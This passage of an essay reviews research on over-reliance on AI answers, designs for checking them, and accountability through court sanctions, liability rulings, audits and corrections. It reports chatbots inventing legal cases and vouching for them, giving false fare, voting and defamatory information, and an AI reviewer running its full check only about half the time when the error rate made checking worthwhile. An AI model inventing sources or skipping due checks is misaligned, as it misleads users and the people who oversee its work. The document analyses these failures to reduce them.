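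*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, without improving their accuracy. However, explanations made no reliable difference to reliance in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The explanations in that experiment quoted the evidence, and participants could open the documents beside the AI's verdict with one click. This probably made it easier to notice when the documents contradicted the verdict.

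Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people clicked on links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time. Keeping the evidence in the same window surely helped, but so did letting participants choose "do more research" without having to do any, so being cautious took no extra work.

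Explanations still made people look at less of the evidence. About 56% of people given an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. People who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less, so the people most likely to accept a mistake may also check the least.

### Which explanations change people's minds

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant documents, while the other covered only part of the subject or came from the model's memory. Participants said which they trusted more, then chose again after seeing truthful notes about both answers. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them.

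Each kind of note appeared in 100 comparisons. Notes that linked each statement to its source moved 27 choices from the worse answer to the better one. A list of sources moved 23, and a notice about what the answer left out moved 19. Participants valued sources on factual questions but often dismissed them on matters of opinion.

The notes explicitly marked answers that had no traceable source, so these results show that people listen to an honest warning, but not that they can find a bad citation themselves. Six of the workers also supplied 60% of the judgements. Even with the notes, participants did not prefer the better answer in 135 comparisons, often because the other answer was clearer or more practical.

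The notice about omissions had the smallest effect, but it is the only one of the three that could have helped the person with the bad back. A notice such as "This answer does not take your blood-pressure tablets into account" would have revealed a gap that a source link could not. The assistant would first have to recognise the gap, and if it can do that, it could ask the person which tablets they take instead.

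### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people before they can accept an answer automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

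When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right one from 8% to 27%. Without AI, 49% of people found it. But across all questions, forcing barely changed accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without.

Forcing must therefore have made people miss some questions they would otherwise have got right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those by about 5 points and raised it by 19 points on the rest. At those rates, forcing would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because the 5-point difference could be due to chance, but many assistants are now right well over 80% of the time on everyday questions.

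Later studies have been discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, a group that also gained little from forcing in the meal study. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues described earlier, people who answered first followed wrong advice more often.

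*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts, some with deliberate errors. One prompt asked people to identify an assumption behind a step in the AI's plan, and another asked what would happen if the most important step failed. Neither reliably reduced over-reliance compared with a plain "Proceed" button, and people asked about failure missed more errors than people asked about assumptions. The prompts had no right or wrong responses, so people could complete them without finding anything.

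### A second opinion

People can also check an answer against another source, but they don't necessarily do so when the answer is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search. 82 people visited other websites for every question, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere.

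Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate, partly because they often accepted the first source that agreed with the chatbot. The researchers had also picked wrong answers that were common in search results. For example, the chatbot said that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Many websites say the same, but bottlenose dolphins did it first.

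People who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to searching the web. The evidence is weak, because the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. Careful users may simply be more likely to consult them. Two assistants that have learned from the same web pages may also give the same wrong answer.

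A developer can make a second model more useful as a check by giving it the question without the first model's answer, which could influence its own. If the two answers conflict, the assistant can tell the user and suggest another source. A pharmacist should likewise hear the question before the assistant's answer. Otherwise they may only judge whether the answer sounds reasonable.

### A separate fact-checking tool

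In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool for checking statistical claims in articles. It has an automatic check, an AI chat, a table of the underlying data and a way to draw charts. In a trial, 22 people used it on a film article containing six planted claims, some misleading or impossible to verify from the data.

Thinh and colleagues compared 79 verdicts with their own labels:

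| Type of claim | Verdicts | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

Participants could see the automatic verdict before giving their own, so the study didn't test people against software. They agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the software did on the misleading and unverifiable claims, and slightly less often on the true ones. Participants missed about half of the misleading claims, although their average confidence across all verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. Most of these mistakes were on the claim that audiences universally prefer serious stories because dramas had the highest average rating. The rating was correct, but the conclusion didn't follow from it.

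The tool was slow to use. Sessions averaged 24 minutes and produced six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including reading time. Most participants were also used to working with charts, and some of those who weren't depended on AI tools they trusted less. A journalist may find four minutes worthwhile, but few people would spend that long on an ordinary question.

### When a check is worth the time

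A check is worth making if it takes less time than it saves on average:

average saving = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches the mistake × cost of the mistake

In this invented example, a wrong answer to a trivia question causes a minute of embarrassment. A wrong answer to the painkiller question puts someone in hospital one time in 50. That person loses two weeks, or about 20,000 minutes, so the average loss per wrong answer is about 400 minutes.

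| | Trivia | Painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the check catches it | 80% | 80% |
| Average cost of a mistake | 1 minute | 400 minutes |
| Average saving from a check | 5 seconds | 32 minutes |
| Time the check takes | 33 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Checking pays if the chance of a mistake is above | 69% | 1.6% |

The person with the bad back should read the leaflet even if the assistant is right 98% of the time, but someone settling a bet about a film can reasonably skip the check. The formula leaves out the harm of rejecting a right answer, but the person with back pain would then only have to treat it with something else.

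People respond to the effort that checking takes. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that over-reliance fell when the task was hard enough to make an explanation worth using and when participants could earn a bonus, and rose when the explanations were harder to understand. They conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. A developer can therefore get more people to check by making checks easier, as Warren and colleagues did when they put the evidence in the same window.

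The same calculation applies to AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed short financial reports drafted by another AI. A full check took nine lookups. The researchers counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but at 5%, just above that threshold, it did the full check 54% of the time.

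Unlike that reviewer, people rarely know the error rate. Checking also takes effort now, while the kidney damage would come next week, if at all. An assistant can help by naming the danger and the quickest way to rule it out, such as reading the names on the packets.

An easy check should usually come first. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a process that catches obvious errors early, then needs steps that take increasing effort, such as consulting an expert. Each further step is worthwhile only if its likely benefit outweighs the effort it takes.

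An assistant saves no time if checking its answer takes as long as finding the answer without it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool can pay for itself in a business even if staff review all its output, as long as reviewing is much cheaper than doing the work. Someone who has to read a whole leaflet to check an answer could have found it there without the assistant. The assistant saves them time if it shows the relevant paragraph beside the answer.

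### Objections to slowing people down

Friction annoys people, and they can turn it off or use a different assistant. In the meal study, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. If someone asks 20 questions a day, a 30-second wait on each would add up to ten minutes, mostly for answers that were right or didn't matter. If the assistant interrupted only one question in 20, the wait would be 30 seconds a day, and the person could take the interruption as a sign that this question was unusual. An optional check for film trivia and a compulsory question about medicines seems a reasonable compromise.

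Checks also catch fewer mistakes as assistants improve. If a check catches 80% of errors, people need about 12 checks to find an error when the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and 125 when it is wrong 1% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that occasional checks would then serve mainly to stop people becoming complacent. That could backfire, since someone who checks 100 answers and finds no mistakes may stop checking.

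The most serious objection is that an assistant may be much more accurate than its users, so encouraging them to rely on their own judgement will add mistakes. The estimate from the meal study supports this. But a good check gives people new information instead of asking for their unaided opinion. Someone who knows nothing about kidneys can still read "ramipril" on a packet, and the assistant doesn't have that fact until they type it in.

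### Matching the check to the stakes

| Question | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Film trivia | None, unless something depends on the answer |
| A date or figure for a report | The source passage beside the answer |
| A summary or a list of exceptions | The full text, with the relevant parts marked |
| A statistical claim someone plans to publish | A fact-checking tool with access to the data |
| A common medicine | A question about other medicines and conditions, then the leaflet |
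| A risky combination of drugs | A pharmacist or doctor, before the person takes anything |

Software can't always tell how much depends on an answer. A question about grapefruit could come from a cook or from someone whose medicine interacts with it. The assistant can sort questions roughly by subject, but users should always be able to ask for a stricter check. The assistant should also skip checks it no longer needs. For example, if the person with the bad back says at the start that they take ramipril and a diuretic, it should send them to a pharmacist straight away.

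### When a check has become a ritual

People can complete a check without examining anything. The clearest sign is that they approve wrong answers about as often as right ones, which designers can measure by planting known mistakes in a test version. Completion rates don't detect the problem, because they count a user who clicks "I have read the source" without opening it as a success.

The time people spend is another clue. If they spend two seconds on a page of side effects, they haven't read it. A reviewer who spends the same few seconds on a complicated answer as on a simple one is probably clicking from habit. Slow checks can also be inadequate, as when people search only until they find one page that agrees with the answer. Asking them what would have changed their mind can reveal this.

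A company that finds these signs should change the task before adding another warning. A user can tick a box that says "I have checked that this is safe with my other medicines" without looking at a packet. If the assistant asks for the names of the medicines instead, the user needs a little longer to answer, but the assistant can use the reply to change its advice.

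## Making someone answerable for the answers

Some wrong answers will get past every check. If the pharmacist had sold Evelyn the ibuprofen and it had damaged her kidneys, the regulator could have taken away the pharmacist's licence, and Evelyn could have sued. Other pharmacists could have criticised the decision, and the pharmacy could have phoned her once it noticed the mistake. An AI assistant has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Courts, fact-checkers and companies have found partial substitutes, but some work much better than others.

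### Licences

No regulator licenses a general assistant to practise pharmacy or law. Software with a medical purpose often needs approval as a medical device, but this depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company may therefore avoid the rules by saying that its assistant does not give medical advice. In practice, the licence that matters usually belongs to a professional who uses the assistant.

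*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, is the best-known example. A passenger sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and one of his lawyers used ChatGPT to look for earlier cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of decisions like this one, counts ten cases that ChatGPT invented. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it said yes. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, who had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

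The database contained 712 decisions by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

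The fall may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 712 of those at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found about a quarter of them later. If the same share of third-quarter cases is still missing, the true figure is about 500 and the fall may disappear. The database also includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem, and a judge is more likely to notice an invented case than a subtle misreading of a real one.

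Courts treat professionals more severely than other people. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from late April and early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Half the lawyers received a financial penalty of $1,000 to $17,200. None of the people representing themselves did, and most received a warning.

Some penalties are much heavier. Georgia's supreme court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's decision because the decision relied on sources that did not exist.

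Even a specialist product doesn't protect the lawyer who uses it. Several of the 50 entries name legal research tools such as CoCounsel, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools of this kind. People can also make this mistake without seeking out an assistant. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court in London. The case apparently came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

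These penalties work partly because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every cited case. Nobody has a similar reason to check what an assistant told someone about ibuprofen, and the person with the bad back has no licence a regulator could threaten.

### Liability

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

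*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is therefore encouraging for people who don't open links. But the decision does not bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. It also concerned the airline's own policy, whereas an assistant that answers questions about any medicine has no single policy page that its answers could contradict.

Other cases concern people harmed by statements about them in AI answers. In early 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishers to fraud and subscription traps after mixing them up with companies that really were dubious. Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that users know they should check AI answers against the links.

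Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected both arguments. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies, so the court treated the claim as Google's own. It compared people who read only the overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page, and held that a company is generally not excused from liability for a statement just because further research could have disproved it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google planned to appeal, so the ruling was not yet final.

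A court in Aachen followed the same reasoning in September 2026, in a case described in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He complained twice, and Google declined to act. The court remarked that Google would have discovered the statements were false if it had put his objections to its own AI. That is a poor test to recommend, because the lawyer in *Mata* also asked the AI to check itself. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable.

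A court in the US state of Georgia reached a different result in 2025, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong and the journalist did not believe the claim. The German cases concerned readers who had no such reason for doubt, so the facts as well as the law may explain the different results.

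Even the German rulings would not help the person with the bad back much. They protect people an answer makes false claims about by ordering the company to stop, but they don't compensate someone who followed bad advice. That person would probably also have to show that the answer caused the kidney damage and that the company owed them a duty of care.

### Peer criticism and independent tests

Experts correct one another in public, and this sometimes catches AI mistakes too. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on the welfare system, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a university researcher, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed its use of an AI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

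Rudge could find the errors because the report was public and he knew the subject. An assistant's answers are mostly private, so outsiders who want to check for errors have to ask it their own questions. Assistants also make it harder to see who is responsible for a claim. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a manager at the European Broadcasting Union complains that AI companies hide bylines and editorial principles from audiences. The Union ran the study of news answers described earlier.

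Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published its first test of chatbots in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** are the claims accurate?
- **Transparency:** does the answer cite good sources and admit uncertainty?
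- **Timeliness:** is the information current?
- **Consistency:** does the chatbot give the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
- **Civic responsibility:** is the answer balanced, and does it avoid spreading misinformation?

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive questions. But some presented old figures as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The assistant in the painkiller example made a similar mistake by giving someone advice that suits most people but might not suit that person.

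Before the November 2026 American elections, researchers commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI systems on voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's account of the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

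ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, which broadly agrees with the other test's 13.9%. Its overall rate of 29% is about twice as high because it also counts the 16% of answers that were only incomplete or unclear.

Chatbots did better than search engines in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The testers wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while four search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%).

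The scoring was arguably generous to the search engines, which failed only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information. A page with one accurate link among several false ones would pass, though a reader might click on a false one. Google, however, objected that such queries are rare. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links.

The chatbots' success probably depends on human fact-checkers. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of other false stories. If assistants draw readers away from the organisations that employ fact-checkers, they could weaken the fact-checking that improves their own answers.

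### What an audit can certify

An audit shows how one version of an assistant answered a specific set of questions on specific dates. The 13.9% figure is good evidence about voting questions in October 2026, but weak evidence about the same chatbots' answers on painkillers, or about the versions that replace them.

The number of different questions matters too. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers from each chatbot, which is plenty for measuring consistency but covers only 22 questions. Even if a chatbot got all 22 right, its error rate on similar questions could be about 13%, because a chatbot with that error rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.87²²).

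Auditors may also test a different version of a chatbot from the one people use. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected that part of the voting test used its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit found comparable results on the ordinary website. Answers can vary from user to user, too. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, MIT researchers told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias.

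An audit result needs an expiry date as well as the model's version and settings, because its maker can replace the model in a month. A pharmacist's exam result, by contrast, stays useful for years because the pharmacist's knowledge changes slowly. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, which should show whether the chatbots improve. It also publishes its questions and model answers, which lets others check its work but also lets a company fix those 22 answers and nothing else. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret.

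An audit could also examine the company's procedures, because these should change more slowly than its models. An auditor could report 50 real mistakes through the ordinary complaint form and record how many the company fixed, how long the fixes took, and whether the errors returned after the next update. The Munich publishers' experience suggests this is worth testing. They emailed Google a complaint on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

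### Telling people that an answer was wrong

A newspaper prints corrections where its readers can see them, and a drug company that recalls a batch contacts the pharmacies that bought it. When an AI company learns that its assistant has been giving a wrong answer, it can correct future answers, but the correction doesn't reach people who have already read the old one. In the Munich case, later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but anyone who had seen the earlier version would have had to search again to see the warning.

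To tell those people, a company would have to do the following:

1. Learn about the mistake from a user, an auditor or its own tests.
2. Search its stored answers for others that made the same claim. Different wording makes this harder, but a model can compare meanings.
3. Decide whether the mistake is serious enough to justify a message.
4. Send the correction to the affected accounts, stating what the answer claimed and what to do now.

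The answer records described earlier make the search possible, but they can't be used to reach someone who saw an AI summary without signing in. Others will have deleted the conversation or passed the answer on to a relative. The company also has to keep health conversations long enough to correct them, which conflicts with deleting them quickly for privacy.

The message would be irrelevant to most people who received it. Suppose the assistant told 10,000 people with high blood pressure that ibuprofen was fine, and 300 of them took a combination of tablets that made it dangerous. Because the assistant never asked which tablets they took, the company couldn't identify those 300 and would have to write to everyone. That seems acceptable for a risk of kidney damage, but people would soon ignore such messages if they also got them for mistakes about film trivia.

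Corrections also need to arrive quickly. In the earlier cases where patients added the painkiller last, kidney injury developed after a median of six and a half days, so a correction sent a week later would have come too late for about half of them. The company could publish a searchable list of serious errors for people it can't contact, though few would look at it. Corrections can limit the damage from a mistake that many people share, but they can't replace asking about the tablets first.

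### Who should bear responsibility

The best argument for making users responsible is that they always make the final decision and often have information nobody else has. Only the person with the bad back could read the names on the packets. Users who can never be at fault also have less reason to check. This argument is strongest for lawyers, who are trained and paid to look up cases. It is weaker for someone who doesn't know that blood-pressure tablets matter, because they can't check for a danger they have never heard of.

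An organisation that deploys an assistant chooses where to put it and lends it a trusted name. Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could have tested the chatbot on them. Customers also have no practical way to find out whose model a company's website uses. But a small pharmacy can't inspect the model it rents, and the maker may change it without warning, so the pharmacy could reasonably ask the maker to share the cost of mistakes that no ordinary test would have revealed.

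The model's maker can correct a mistake for everyone at once. The Munich court relied partly on this kind of control, reasoning that only Google could influence its AI and algorithms. It also pointed out that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites never made the false claim. The case doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a maker and a deployer, because Google was both.

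Makers can reply that they cannot foresee every use of a general model, and liability for every error would lead them to refuse useful questions. This is a serious concern because refusals also leave people with untreated pain or send them to worse sources. But Google did not show the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, and a rule could limit liability to mistakes that reasonable testing would have found.

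Economists who study accident law often recommend placing responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm with the least time and expense. Suppose a million people a year ask an assistant about ibuprofen and blood pressure. If each spends five minutes checking a leaflet, they spend about 83,000 hours. If the maker can get the assistant to ask users about their tablets with 1,000 hours of work, and each user takes 30 seconds to reply, the total is about 9,300 hours. By that reasoning, the maker should be responsible if the assistant fails to ask, and users should be responsible for replying accurately.

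By that principle, responsibility would depend on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The assistant routinely approves ibuprofen without asking about other medicines | The model's maker |
| A pharmacy tells the assistant to keep answers short, and it stops asking | The pharmacy |
| The assistant accurately quotes a pharmacy leaflet that is out of date | The pharmacy |
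| A pharmacist passes on the answer without checking it | The pharmacist |
| The assistant explains the danger and asks about tablets, but the user takes ibuprofen without checking | The user |

Courts can divide responsibility when more than one party is at fault. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented cases, but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

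### Whether a disclaimer should change this

Many assistants display a notice that AI can make mistakes. Companies can fairly defend this notice because it is true, and because someone who ignores a clear warning bears some responsibility for the result. In the Walters case, the journalist also acted in line with the warnings, since he didn't believe the answer.

A disclaimer may let a company claim an expert's authority while refusing an expert's duties. A company that advertises better health and has its assistant answer in a doctor's tone encourages people to rely on the assistant. If the company then warns in small print that nobody should, it benefits from people's trust but leaves them to bear the harm from the assistant's mistakes. Philosophers such as Mizrahi, who tie authority to responsibility, would say that the company can't honestly claim authority without accepting responsibility.

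A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" also gives users very little to act on because, like the blanket warnings described earlier, it appears under right and wrong answers alike. A specific warning, like the one in the improved painkiller answer, deserves more legal weight because the user can act on it before taking any tablets.

A company that doesn't want an adviser's duties can offer a reference work instead, as long as its assistant doesn't give personal advice, such as telling a user that ibuprofen is fine for them.
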